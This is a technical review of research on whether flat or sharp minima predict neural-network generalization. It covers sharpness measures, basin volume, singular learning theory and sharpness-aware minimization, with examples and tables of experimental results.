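Andriushchenko and colleagues also studied diagonal linear networks, which are simple enough to show what each kind of sharpness captures. A diagonal linear network has two weights, uᵢ and vᵢ, for each input feature xᵢ, and its output is the sum of uᵢvᵢxᵢ, so it is a linear model with coefficients βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. If the features are uncorrelated and have the same scale, the curvature at a minimum is vᵢ² for uᵢ and uᵢ² for vᵢ.

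As in the two-weight network, rescaling changes these curvatures but not the coefficient, and a suitable choice of perturbations can cancel this effect. If the noise variance is proportional to |uᵢ|/|vᵢ| for uᵢ and to |vᵢ|/|uᵢ| for vᵢ, each weight contributes |uᵢvᵢ| = |βᵢ|. Up to a constant factor, average-case sharpness is then the sum of the |βᵢ|, and worst-case sharpness is the largest |βᵢ|.

Suppose two networks fit the training data equally well, one using a single feature and the other using four.

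| Coefficients | Average-case sharpness: sum of sizes | Worst-case sharpness: largest size | Average-case with noise proportional to each weight: sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (½, ½, ½, ½) | 2 | ½ | 1 |

If the true coefficients are sparse, meaning that most are zero, the network with one feature is more likely to be right, and it is also flatter by average-case sharpness. If every feature matters about equally, the network with lower worst-case sharpness is the better choice. The usual adaptive scaling, in the last column, gives both networks the same sharpness. All three measures are unaffected by rescaling, so invariance is not a reason to prefer one over another.

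The formulas are idealized, because with perfectly uncorrelated features only one set of coefficients would fit the data. They held approximately in an experiment with 200 networks, 200 features and a true solution in which 90% of the coefficients were zero. An average-case measure of the right kind ranked the networks by test loss with a τ of about 0.8, but could be inversely related to the worst-case measure. The researchers knew in advance that the true solution was sparse, whereas nobody has comparable knowledge of what ImageNet or human language requires.

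### Better networks that are sharper

Weight decay usually improves accuracy, but *Flatness is a False Friend* shows that it often makes networks sharper. This is again because confident outputs flatten the standard classification loss. Weight decay keeps weights small, which makes outputs less confident and keeps curvature high.

The effect appears even in logistic regression, which has no hidden layers and no bad local minima. On MNIST, stronger weight decay raised test accuracy from 93.48% to 94.08% and the largest Hessian eigenvalue from 12.26 to 15.84. For a 164-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, weight decay raised accuracy from 73.12% to 77.36%, while the Frobenius norm of the Hessian (the square root of the sum of its squared eigenvalues) rose 60-fold. Changing the optimizer could have a similar effect. A variant of Adam that averages weights over training beat SGD on CIFAR-100,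 although the largest Hessian eigenvalue at its solution was almost 40 times higher.

Those are raw Hessian measures. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, looked for the same pattern with measures that include relative flatness and the Fisher–Rao norm, which also resists rescaling. They trained ResNets, VGG networks and vision transformers on small images, with and without weight decay, data augmentation and SAM, using matching random seeds. The regularized networks were often sharper, but they also tended to be more accurate, better calibrated, more robust to corrupted images and more consistent from one run to the next.

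Among the unregularized networks, flatter ones had a smaller gap between training and test error. Among networks trained with both augmentation and SAM, flatter ones did not. Mason-Williams and colleagues describe this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Andriushchenko and colleagues found a similar pattern in their ResNets.

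Their explanation is that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function a network has learned. In an artificial two-class task, they made the boundary between the classes tighter, and networks became sharper but still classified new points perfectly. This is good evidence that sharpness need not mean memorization. The explanation has weaker support for the image results, because they have no separate measure of the complexity of an image classifier's function. Lower confidence could explain part of those results, since regularized networks often fit their training data less confidently, and both relative flatness and the Fisher–Rao norm shrink as confidence grows. But confidence is unlikely to explain every case where sharpness fails to predict test error. Rescaling the outputs largely removes its effect, and the correlations that Andriushchenko and colleagues found were still unreliable.

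### Where flatness provably helps

Ding, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2022) proved in *Flat minima generalize for low-rank matrix recovery* that the flattest solutions are the correct ones in some simple models. One task is to reconstruct a matrix from a limited number of measurements when its rows are mixtures of only a few patterns. The model writes the matrix as a product of two factors that are larger than necessary, so many wrong matrices fit the measurements perfectly. Under standard statistical assumptions, the flattest fits, meaning those with the smallest Hessian trace, recover the true matrix exactly. The result also covers networks with one hidden layer and a quadratic activation. For matrix completion, where each measurement reveals a single entry, they proved only a weaker form of recovery, although their experiments suggested that recovery is exact there too.

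As in the sparse case above, flatness works here because it favors the kind of simplicity the true matrix has, which in this case is low rank. With random measurements, the trace is roughly proportional to the sum of the squared entries of both factors. For a given matrix, the smallest possible value of this sum is twice the sum of the matrix's singular values, and minimizing the sum of singular values is a well-known way to find low-rank matrices.

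*Flatness and Generalization* extends such results to two-layer networks with ReLU and similar activations. The label depends on only a few directions in the input space (a multi-index model), the inputs are Gaussian, there are as many examples as input dimensions, and the network is wide enough to fit all the examples exactly. The paper proves that rescaling cannot hide the sharpness of one natural class of bad solutions, those whose hidden units point away from the relevant directions. For ReLU networks with n examples, even the flattest rescaled version of such a solution has a trace about √n times the theoretical lower bound, or roughly 100 times for 10,000 examples.

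Another theorem covers targets that are sums of functions, each depending on a single direction in the input. For these targets, any exact fit whose trace is within a constant factor of the minimum has a test loss that approaches the best possible as the number of examples, n, grows. The theorem requires that a small network can approximate the target very closely and that the labels are almost free of noise. With twice as many hidden units as examples, the noise must shrink faster than 1/n, which for 10,000 examples means roughly one ten-thousandth of the signal.

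The experiments in *Flatness and Generalization* fixed the hidden weights at random values and then solved for the flattest output weights. The flattest solutions usually had a low test loss, but not when a ReLU network learned a target that depended on a single direction, or when the target was too complex for a two-layer network. The flattest solutions also generalize badly in known counterexamples, though these use inputs whose coordinates take only two values.

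These theorems support something close to the weak hypothesis, but only for solutions near the minimum possible sharpness. They do not imply that the flatter of two ordinary networks will have the lower error. This is one way to reconcile them with the transformer results, since nothing suggests that any of those transformers was close to the flattest possible fit. No training method is generally guaranteed to find fits that flat, so the theorems give little practical guidance yet.

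### Published verdicts on flat minima

Diego Granziol wrote in *Flatness is a False Friend* that traditional Hessian measures "should be abandoned when considering generalisation". The weight decay experiments justify this for raw curvature under the standard classification loss, but they do not by themselves discredit measures that correct for the scale of the weights and outputs.

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested corrected measures and still advised researchers to avoid "blanket statements like 'flatter minima generalize better'". They argue that whether such a statement is true depends on the data, the type of model and whether training starts from random or pretrained weights. They also call for rethinking the idea that the test loss surface is a shifted copy of the training loss surface. Mason-Williams and colleagues write that flatness "should not be treated as a universal proxy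 for generalisation", although they do not consider it irrelevant. *Position* (2025) extends the criticism beyond flatness, arguing that many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile.

Jiang and colleagues, however, called sharpness measures promising candidates for further research, though this was before the transformer results. Mason-Williams and colleagues list more recent defenders, including Lee and Yoon, who in 2025 linked flat minima to more robust reinforcement learning agents, and Han and colleagues, who argue that generalization requires low relative flatness. *Flatness and Generalization* concedes that the claim "flat interpolators generalize" may be false when rescaling is possible, and defends it only for the flattest interpolators. Neither this narrower claim nor Han and colleagues' claim implies that sharpness can rank ordinary trained networks by test error.

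## Basin volume as a replacement for curvature

Curvature measures may predict test error poorly in part because they measure the loss surface at a single point. A network's minima usually form connected sets, like the curve w₁w₂ = 1 in the two-weight network, and the second derivatives at one point provide little information about how far such a set extends. Some researchers therefore measure basin volume instead, which is the volume of the nearby region of weight space where the loss stays below some threshold.

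### Where second derivatives vanish

If all N eigenvalues of the Hessian are positive, the volume of weights with a loss within ε of the minimum is proportional to ε^(N/2) divided by the square root of the eigenvalues' product. A single zero eigenvalue makes this formula infinite, and trained networks have many eigenvalues close to zero. In *Entropy-SGD*, Chaudhari, Choromanska and colleagues (2016) found that 94% of the eigenvalues for a convolutional network with about 47,000 weights had absolute values below 0.0001.

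A minimum is degenerate if its Hessian has zero eigenvalues, and the Hessian does not determine how wide the minimum is in the corresponding directions. The functions w⁴ and w⁶ both have a second derivative of zero at w = 0, but w⁴ stays below 0.0001 over a width of 0.2 and w⁶ over a width of about 0.43.

Some degeneracy comes from rescaling, which is possible in any ReLU network, but some depends on what the network has learned. For example, if a hidden unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any value without affecting the output. A network that solves its task with fewer units has more weights that can vary in this way, which is the main reason to expect volume to reflect simplicity.

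### The learning coefficient

Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, a theory of Bayesian statistics for models with degenerate minima. Its central quantity is the learning coefficient, λ. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines a version for the neighborhood of a single minimum. As ε approaches zero, the volume of nearby weights with a loss within ε of the minimum shrinks like ε^λ, sometimes multiplied by a power of log(1/ε).

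Two functions on the square where x and y both range from −1 to 1 show the difference. The points where x² + y² is below ε form a disc of area πε. The points where x²y² is below ε form a cross along the two axes, with area 4√ε(1 + ln(1/√ε)). Up to a factor of ½, x²y² is the loss of the two-weight network when the correct output is 0 instead of 1.

| Loss | Area for ε = 0.0001 | Area for ε = 0.000001 | λ |
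|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | 0.0003 | 0.000003 | 1 |
| x²y² | 0.22 | 0.03 | ½, with a log factor |

A hundredfold cut in ε shrinks the disc a hundredfold but the cross only about sevenfold.

λ does not measure flatness in the usual sense. A minimum with N weights and no zero eigenvalues has λ = N/2 whether its curvatures are 1 or 1,000, and only degeneracy lowers it. Smooth changes of coordinates leave λ alone, so it is ½ at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) in the two-weight network, although the second point is much sharper. It also refines Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's argument about message length, because λ is roughly the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small error.

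In Bayesian learning, λ affects which solution is most probable. A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every setting of the weights and updates it on n examples. The region around a minimum with average loss L then has a probability roughly proportional to e^(−nL) × n^(−λ). Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.11 and λ = 10, and a more complex one has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 50. The simple solution is more probable until the learner has seen about 43,000 examples, after which the complex one is. If the losses are equal, the solution with the lower λ gains probability as the data grow. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) uses this competition between solutions to explain grokking, and finds that estimates of λ track the onset of generalization.

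The theory also predicts that a Bayesian learner's error on new data exceeds the lowest possible error by about λ/n. Lau and colleagues trained a network with 1.9 million weights on the 60,000 MNIST digits and estimated λ at around 1,000, which gives an excess of 0.017. Without degeneracy, λ would be about 930,000 and the excess would be 15.5, far more than the total error of 2.3 from guessing evenly among the ten digits.

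### Estimating λ, and the gap between Bayes and SGD

To estimate λ without computing a volume, Lau and colleagues run gradient descent from the trained weights, with added noise and a pull back toward the starting point. They multiply the average rise in loss along the way by n/ln n. With n = 60,000 examples, an estimate of 1,000 corresponds to an average rise of 0.18. Each direction with ordinary curvature adds ½ to the estimate, however steep it is, because the weights move less far in steep directions. A direction in which the loss grows like w⁴ adds only ¼.

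The estimates matched the known values for deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights. Most nonlinear networks have no known values to check against. Daniel Murfet, a co-author, told Filan in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* that he trusts changes in the estimate during training more than its absolute size. In a residual network on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum lowered the estimate and raised test accuracy. As with curvature, each of these settings could have affected the estimate and test accuracy separately.

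A more basic difficulty is that SGD is not Bayesian learning. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) shows how they differ even in a simple bowl. Suppose the curvature is 1 in one direction and 100 in the other, and training starts from random points spread equally in both. A Bayesian posterior is 10 times wider in the gentle direction. Gradient descent with tiny steps shrinks the distance to the minimum in each direction by a factor of e^(−curvature × time), so by time 0.1 the points are spread about 20,000 times wider in the gentle direction, and the ratio keeps growing. Scherlis and Belrose therefore suggest that volume may determine which basin training ends up in, but not where in the basin it stops. Murfet told Filan that nobody has proved a link between the Bayesian posterior and SGD, and that he doesn't expect a proof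 soon.

The theory could fail for large networks even if training were Bayesian, because its predictions hold for a fixed number of weights as the number of examples goes to infinity. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, a forum post, argues that a real network might need exponentially many examples to reach that limit. A tiny change to the loss can also remove exact degeneracy. Adding one millionth of x² + y² to x²y² changes the area at ε = 0.0001 by less than 1%, but it raises λ from ½ to 1, because λ depends only on what happens as ε approaches zero. The post concludes that the estimates measure something useful about a network, but that the theory of singularities often does not explain them. That conclusion seems right for the results on nonlinear networks so far.

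### The volume hypothesis

In 2022, Chiang and colleagues proposed that, among weights that fit the training data, those that generalize well take up far more volume than those that don't. If this volume hypothesis is right, almost any search that reaches a low training loss will probably find a network that generalizes well, and gradient descent doesn't need a special bias toward such networks.

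The most direct test is to guess weights at random until a network fits its training data. Peleg and Hein did this in 2024 with up to 32 examples and got worse networks than those trained by SGD. Yang and colleagues used methods from molecular physics to estimate volumes on larger data sets, and found that typical low-loss networks often did as well as those trained by SGD. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, tried to reconcile these results by varying the amount of data. They used networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1, and a sampling method that estimates how many of the possible networks reach each test accuracy. For their smallest network, the table gives the most common test accuracy among networks that fit every training example, and the test accuracy of networks trained by full-batch gradient descent.

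| Data set | Training examples | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that basin volume matters more and the optimizer matters less as the training set grows. The gap in accuracy shrinks, but partly because both methods improve. With 30 examples from MNIST, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent, and with 600 it made 2.2 times as many. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. So the reconciliation is plausible but not established, and gradient descent was still clearly better with 600 examples.

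Other tests measure the volume around individual trained networks. Huang and colleagues introduced the usual method in 2020. It picks random directions, finds the distance r at which the loss crosses a threshold in each, and averages r^N, where N is the number of weights. With a million weights, a 1% longer radius means a volume about 10^4,300 times larger. Raising r to such a high power makes the estimates unreliable, because the longest radius in the sample dominates the average and random directions nearly always miss the longest radii. Scherlis and Belrose found that the plain method can underestimate the volume by millions of orders of magnitude, and improved it by sampling flat directions more often.

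Huang and colleagues "poisoned" the training of some networks, for instance by adding mislabeled examples, so that the networks would fit their training data but generalize badly. The poisoned networks had much smaller basin volumes than normal ones. Scherlis and Belrose found the same for an image classifier with 3.4 million weights, although the poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training and fell below the normal one only after about 30,000 steps.

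These results support the volume hypothesis because they would explain why ordinary training doesn't produce such bad networks. But a poisoned network also has to fit more examples than a normal one, and that alone could shrink the volume of its basin.

### More data, smaller minima

Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, separated these explanations by adding correctly labeled examples instead. They trained networks on increasing amounts of data, from 60 to 60,000 examples for MNIST, and measured the basin volume around each network using the loss on the same small training set. The basin included every weight setting that could be reached in a straight line from the trained network while the loss stayed below 0.1. They used 500 random directions per network, adjusted by filter normalization.

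On the loss surface of the 60 MNIST examples, the network trained on only those examples had the largest basin volume and a test accuracy of 67.5%. The network trained on all 60,000 had a much smaller volume and an accuracy of 97.7%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 19.7% with 50 examples to 52.8% with the full data set, and the more accurate networks again had smaller volumes. The mean and minimum radii mostly ranked the MNIST networks in the same order as volume did, so a few unusual directions are unlikely to explain the result.

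Volume also shrank when they measured each network on its own training set. On MNIST, the longest radius fell roughly as the number of examples to the power −0.18, so a thousand times more data cut it to about 28%. Because the network had about 235,000 weights, this reduced the volume by a factor of around 10^129,000.

These findings contradict the idea that larger minima generalize better, but not the idea that training finds large minima. For the image data sets, the network trained on a given set had a larger volume on that set than any network trained on more data. This would explain why training on 60 examples never finds the excellent solution, even though it also fits them. On two other tasks, modular arithmetic and separating two spirals of points, training on larger sets sometimes found minima that were not the largest. Fan and colleagues suggest that many small minima could add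 up to a large total volume. If so, measurements of single minima can hardly refute the volume hypothesis.

These results are not a reason to train for sharpness. The better networks had learned from thousands of additional images, and nothing in the 60 examples distinguishes their minima from the many sharp ones that generalize badly. Mislabeled data shrank the volume more than the same amount of correct data did. Fan and colleagues found that, with the training set fixed, smaller batches gave both larger volumes and better accuracy, as Keskar and colleagues would expect. Volume can thus be a reasonable guide when comparing networks trained on the same data, but it can mislead when the training data differ.

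### Would broad basins predict the algorithm?

Some AI alignment researchers hoped to use basins to influence which algorithm a network learns, as well as to predict test error. If each algorithm a network could learn had its own basin, and training favored broad basins, developers might shape the loss surface so that an algorithm with the intended behavior had the broadest one. The forum post *Visible loss landscape basins don’t correspond to distinct algorithms* describes this hope and argues that grokking undermines it. When Nanda and colleagues analyzed a network that had learned modular addition, they found that the general algorithm had started forming almost at the beginning of training, while memorization still determined the outputs. The network had not stayed in a memorization basin until it happened to leave. By analogy, an unwanted algorithm could develop while the visible basin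 still seemed to correspond to a harmless one.

One commenter replied that every new piece of circuitry puts the network in a different basin, so it passes through dozens of them before settling in the largest. This preserves the claim that training ends in the largest basin, but it makes basins so narrow that observing one no longer reveals where training is heading. The claim is also hard to reconcile with Fan and colleagues' results. In their modular arithmetic networks, volume fell steadily as test accuracy rose, so by their measure training ended in a smaller basin than the one it was in when grokking began.

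*Why I stopped being into basin broadness* argues that researchers might as well study the Jacobian (how the outputs respond to each weight) directly instead of the Hessian, because the Jacobian is what matters for generalization. The Hessian is the sum of two parts. One depends on the Jacobian, and the other multiplies the remaining error by the second derivatives of the outputs. In the two-weight network, the off-diagonal entry 2w₁w₂ − 1 is the sum of w₁w₂, from the Jacobian, and w₁w₂ − 1, the error. At a perfect fit the error is zero, so only the Jacobian part is left.

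A commenter replied that singular learning theory keeps what was right about broad basins. Second derivatives cannot distinguish the minima of w⁴ and w⁶, but the theory's learning coefficient λ can, since it is ¼ for w⁴ and ⅙ for w⁶. The commenter added that the theory's predictions already hold at around 200 examples, which is hard to reconcile with the argument that large networks may need exponentially many. The reply addresses the complaint about second derivatives better than it supports the original hope for broad basins. λ can be used to rank two known solutions for a Bayesian learner, but Murfet told Filan that it is hard to say which one SGD will reach if they are far apart in weight space.

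### Training for volume

Researchers have trained networks to seek volume since at least 2016. Chaudhari and colleagues' method, Entropy-SGD, maximizes "local entropy", the logarithm of

∫ exp(−L(w′) − ½γ‖w′ − w‖²) dw′,

which is large when many weights w′ near w have a low loss. The number γ sets how near they must be. With one weight and γ = 1, a minimum with zero loss and a curvature of 10,000 scores about −4.6, leaving out a shared constant. A minimum with a loss of 0.5 and a curvature of 1 scores −0.8, so the method prefers it despite its higher loss.

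Computing the integral is infeasible for a real network, but its gradient requires only the average position of the low-loss weights nearby. Entropy-SGD estimates that average by running 5 to 20 steps of noisy SGD, kept close to the current weights, and then moves the weights toward the average. On image and text tasks, its error on new data was comparable to that of strong baselines, and it trained recurrent networks about twice as fast as SGD. Lau and colleagues later confirmed on MNIST that it reaches minima with a lower estimated λ than SGD does.

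In *Entropic gradient descent algorithms and wide flat minima* (2020), Pittorino, Lucibello and colleagues got better results by starting with a small γ and raising it during training, so that the search begins broad and then narrows. They also tested Replicated-SGD, which trains several copies of a network and pulls them toward their average. Both methods found flatter minima and lowered test error on standard image classifiers, including ResNets and EfficientNets, with the same amount of computation.

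These gains may not be due to volume. A few noisy steps give only a rough estimate of local entropy. Pittorino and colleagues also note that when certain settings, including the noise and γ, are zero, Entropy-SGD becomes Lookahead, an optimizer that moves the weights toward the point reached by several ordinary steps. Averaging over those steps could improve a network by itself.

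## Sharpness-aware minimization

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) takes two gradient computations for each move toward a wide region of low loss, compared with 5 to 20 for Entropy-SGD. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) introduced the method in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* and reported lower test error on nearly every image benchmark they tried. Their results are the strongest evidence that training methods should target flatness, but researchers dispute whether flatness is why SAM works.

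### Two gradients per step

Ordinary training lowers the loss L at the current weights w. SAM tries to lower the worst loss within a distance ρ of them:

minimize over w: max L(w + ε), over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ.

Foret and colleagues took this objective from a PAC-Bayes bound. The bound's other term grows with the size of the weights, and they replaced it with ordinary weight decay.

Finding the worst ε exactly would take a separate search at every step, so SAM treats the loss as linear near w. A linear function rises fastest along its gradient g, so the worst change of length ρ is

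ε = ρg/‖g‖.

SAM computes a second gradient at w + ε, then goes back to w and uses that gradient to take its step. Each step takes about twice as much computation as a step of SGD. The exact derivative of the objective has another term, because ε depends on w. Foret and colleagues dropped this term to save computation, and in an initial experiment, including it made the results worse.

For the loss L = ½(100x² + y²), the gradient at the point (0.1, 1) is (10, 1). With ρ = 0.05, SAM's perturbation ε is about (0.0498, 0.0050), and the gradient at the shifted point is about (14.98, 1.005). SAM's step is therefore about 50% longer than gradient descent's along x, the steep direction, and 0.5% longer along y. In general, SAM multiplies the part of the gradient along an eigenvector with curvature λ by about 1 + ρλ/‖g‖.

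In this example the curvature is the same everywhere, so SAM cannot find a flatter place. It can find one in the two-weight network with loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². Gradient descent stops once it reaches the curve w₁w₂ = 1, but SAM keeps moving because ε has length ρ however small the gradient is. SAM steps back and forth across the curve, and near the curve each step shrinks w₁² − w₂² by a fraction of about 2ηρ², where η is a small learning rate. With η = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, it takes about 3,000 steps to get from (3.57, 0.28), where the curvature is 12.8, to about (2.55, 0.39), where it is 6.6. The network's predictions hardly change along the way.

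*The Dynamics of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* describes the same behavior more generally, as bouncing across a ravine while drifting slowly toward a smaller top eigenvalue. *Practical Sharpness-Aware Minimization Cannot Converge All the Way to Optima* (2023) argues that this bouncing can keep the method from fully converging to an optimum.

Several variants are designed to reduce SAM's computation. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Improves Language Model Generalization* (2021) uses an approximation that cuts the running time from twice that of ordinary training to about 1.2 times. *SAMPa* (2024) parallelizes the method, and *Momentum-SAM* (2024) is designed to avoid the extra computation altogether. Kwon and colleagues' ASAM still computes both gradients but scales ε to the size of each weight.

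### Gains on images and noisy labels

Because a SAM step takes twice as much computation as an SGD step, Foret and colleagues let SGD train for up to twice as many epochs on CIFAR and used the better SGD result. The ImageNet rows below similarly compare 200 epochs of SAM with the better of 200 and 400 epochs of SGD.

| Network | Data | Test error, SGD | Test error, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, basic augmentation | CIFAR-10 | 3.5% | 2.7% |
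| WideResNet, basic augmentation | CIFAR-100 | 18.8% | 16.5% |
| PyramidNet, heavily regularized | CIFAR-100 | 10.6% | 10.3% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 22.3% | 21.4% |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 20.3% | 18.5% |

SAM also reduced overfitting. Between 200 and 400 epochs, the error of a ResNet-101 on ImageNet rose from 20.9% to 22.3% with SGD, but fell from 19.4% to 19.0% with SAM. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, the largest Hessian eigenvalue was about 24 without SAM and 1 with it.

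The gains were much larger when Foret and colleagues gave some of the CIFAR-10 training images random wrong labels. The table shows accuracy on correctly labeled test images. Besides SGD and mixup, it includes MentorMix, a more complex method designed for noisy labels.

| Wrong labels | SGD | Mixup | SAM | MentorMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84.8% | 93.0% | 95.1% | 95.6% |
| 40% | 68.8% | 90.0% | 93.4% | 94.2% |
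| 60% | 48.2% | 83.8% | 90.5% | 91.3% |
| 80% | 26.2% | 70.2% | 77.9% | 81.0% |

SAM nearly matched the specialized method, although nobody had designed it for this problem.

### Results across 42 tasks

SAM's record outside image classification is less consistent. *When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?* (Kaddour, Silva and colleagues, 2022) tested SAM on 42 tasks involving images, text and graphs, and tuned ρ for each. On CIFAR-100, SAM raised the accuracy of two convolutional networks by 1.8 and 2.3 percentage points, but a vision transformer's by only 0.2. It raised the average score on nine of ten language tasks, mostly by less than one point.

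On graph data, such as molecules and citation networks, SAM clearly helped in only 4 of 12 cases. It improved the prediction of links between papers by 1.3 points with one architecture and worsened it by 0.3 points with another. It did not help either network that predicted protein functions. SAM also made little difference to networks that learned from CIFAR-10 images without labels, with changes from −0.25 to +0.14 points.

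SAM lowered performance by at most 0.33 points on any task, so trying it carries little risk apart from the computation. But Kaddour and colleagues mostly took the learning rate and other shared settings from earlier work, so their comparison can't show how much of SAM's advantage would remain if the baseline's learning rate were retuned.

One success of sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is hard to explain by flat minima. When training a network to summarize Python code, SAM stopped at what appeared to be a saddle point. The training loss there was much higher than at Adam's solution, and the test loss was slightly higher, but the network trained with SAM produced summaries that scored better.

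### Why small subsets of data matter

Foret and colleagues split each batch across several processors and let each one compute its own perturbation ε from its m examples. They found that smaller values of m tended to give better test accuracy. This form of SAM minimizes the average of the worst-case losses for these small groups of examples, with each group's worst case computed separately.

Suppose two examples have gradients of 3 and −3 with respect to a weight. The average gradient is zero, so to first order, a shared change to the weight does not raise the average loss. Changing the weight separately for each example, by ρ in the direction that increases its loss, raises each loss by about 3ρ. Computing perturbations over small groups therefore penalizes differences between examples' gradients that a single shared perturbation misses.

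Once a network fits every example perfectly, the gradient of each example's loss is zero, so the rise in loss under a small perturbation depends only on curvature. If the network has one output and uses squared loss, the Hessian for a single example then has one nonzero eigenvalue, which equals its trace. SAM with a separate perturbation for each example therefore penalizes the trace of the whole Hessian, whereas SAM with a shared perturbation penalizes its largest eigenvalue. Given a minimum with eigenvalues 10 and 0 and another with eigenvalues 6 and 6, SAM with separate perturbations favors the first, and SAM with a shared perturbation favors the second. Wen, Ma and Li (2022) prove that stochastic SAM regularizes a different notion of sharpness from full-batch SAM, and suggest that the stochastic notion matters more in practice.

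Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022) argued in *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization* that the importance of small groups undermines the usual justification for SAM. The derivation of the PAC-Bayes bound suggests either adding random noise to the weights or using one worst-case perturbation for the whole training set, but they found that neither improved generalization much. The bound also covers SAM with small groups, but only because the average of the groups' separate worst-case losses is at least as high as the worst-case loss under a shared perturbation. It therefore gives a weaker guarantee for small groups, even though they work better.

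Random noise also penalizes the trace, so its result is further evidence against the trace as an explanation, although the penalty may be too weak to matter. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also found that lower sharpness measured on small groups did not always mean better generalization. *On Statistical Properties of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023), by contrast, shows that in some simple models SAM has both lower sharpness and a statistical advantage over gradient descent, and treats this as confirmation of the link between sharpness and generalization. But SAM could produce both effects without one causing the other.

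### Equally flat networks that memorize or generalize

In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) asked whether the flattest networks always generalize, and whether SAM fails when they don't. Each input in their task was a list of 30 numbers, all +1 or −1, and the correct output was the product of the first two. They trained small networks with one hidden ReLU layer on 100 examples, measured sharpness by the Hessian trace, and used SAM with one perturbation per example.

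Whether the flattest networks generalize depends on details of the architecture. Wen and colleagues proved that they all do when the hidden units have no bias (a constant added before the ReLU) and there are somewhat more examples than input dimensions. In this setting, SAM found a network that generalized perfectly.

A hidden unit with a bias can be nonzero on one training input and zero on all the others. A network with 100 such units fits the training set perfectly but outputs 0 for nearly all of the roughly one billion possible inputs. It is also among the flattest networks that fit the data. At a perfect fit, the trace is proportional to the squared length of the output's gradient, averaged over the examples. If only one hidden unit is active on an example, with value a and outgoing weight v, this squared length is v²‖x‖² + a², where x includes an extra 1 for the bias. Since va must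 equal the label, +1 or −1, the squared length is at least 2‖x‖, or about 11.1 here.

The memorizing network reaches this minimum for every example. A network with four hidden units, one for each combination of the first two inputs, also does this and is right on every possible input. In the experiment, SAM reached a flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay, but did much worse on new inputs.

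Wen and colleagues then divided the hidden layer's values by their overall length, a simplified form of layer normalization. Memorizing networks were still among the flattest possible, but SAM now found a network that generalized almost perfectly. Something other than flatness must have determined which of the equally flat networks it reached. The task is artificial, but the result rules out low sharpness as a complete explanation of why SAM works.

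### Label noise and early stopping

With noisy labels, a network's test accuracy often peaks partway through training and then falls as the network memorizes the wrong labels. In *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?* (Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan, 2024), the peak came long before the loss converged, so the flatness of the final minimum cannot explain SAM's advantage at the peak.

Baek and colleagues split each example's gradient into two factors, the error in the predicted probabilities and the Jacobian of the outputs. A linear model's Jacobian does not depend on its weights, so SAM can change only the error. If a yes-or-no classifier gives the labeled class a score of z, the error is σ(−z), where σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)), and SAM changes it to σ(−z + ρ‖x‖).

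If ρ‖x‖ = 1, SAM multiplies the weight of a well-fitted example with z = 3 by 2.5, but that of a badly fitted example with z = −3 by only 1.03. Networks usually fit correctly labeled examples first, so these examples influence training for longer under SAM.

In deep networks the same reweighting occurs but matters little. Baek and colleagues trained a residual network on CIFAR-10 with 30% wrong labels, applying SAM's perturbation to one factor at a time. Peak accuracy was 52.5% with SGD and 69.5% with full SAM. Perturbing only the error gave 54.1%, and perturbing only the Jacobian gave 69.2%.

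In a two-layer linear network, perturbing the Jacobian is roughly equivalent to penalizing large hidden values and large last-layer weights. With noisy labels, adding such penalties to SGD raised its accuracy to 60.8%, an improvement about half as large as SAM's. With clean labels, the penalties added only about 1 point, compared with 8 for SAM. They explain part of SAM's success with noisy labels but little of its advantage with clean ones. The experiments left out data augmentation and learning-rate schedules, so the sizes of these gains may differ with stronger training recipes.

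### SAM in the last few epochs

In ordinary image classification, by contrast, SAM seems to matter mainly late in training. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Efficiently Selects Flatter Minima Late in Training*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained networks with SGD and switched to SAM near the end. With a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, using SAM for only the last one to five of 200 epochs gave about the same test error as using it throughout, and lowered the largest Hessian eigenvalue to about the same level. Using SAM only early in training had little effect on either.

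In their theory, after the switch SAM first escapes the minimum that SGD found, at an exponential rate, and then quickly settles at a flatter point in the same valley. Kaddour and colleagues had found that full SAM training ends in a different basin from ordinary training, with a barrier of high loss in between. If a few late epochs of SAM give the same accuracy, reaching that other basin is probably not essential.

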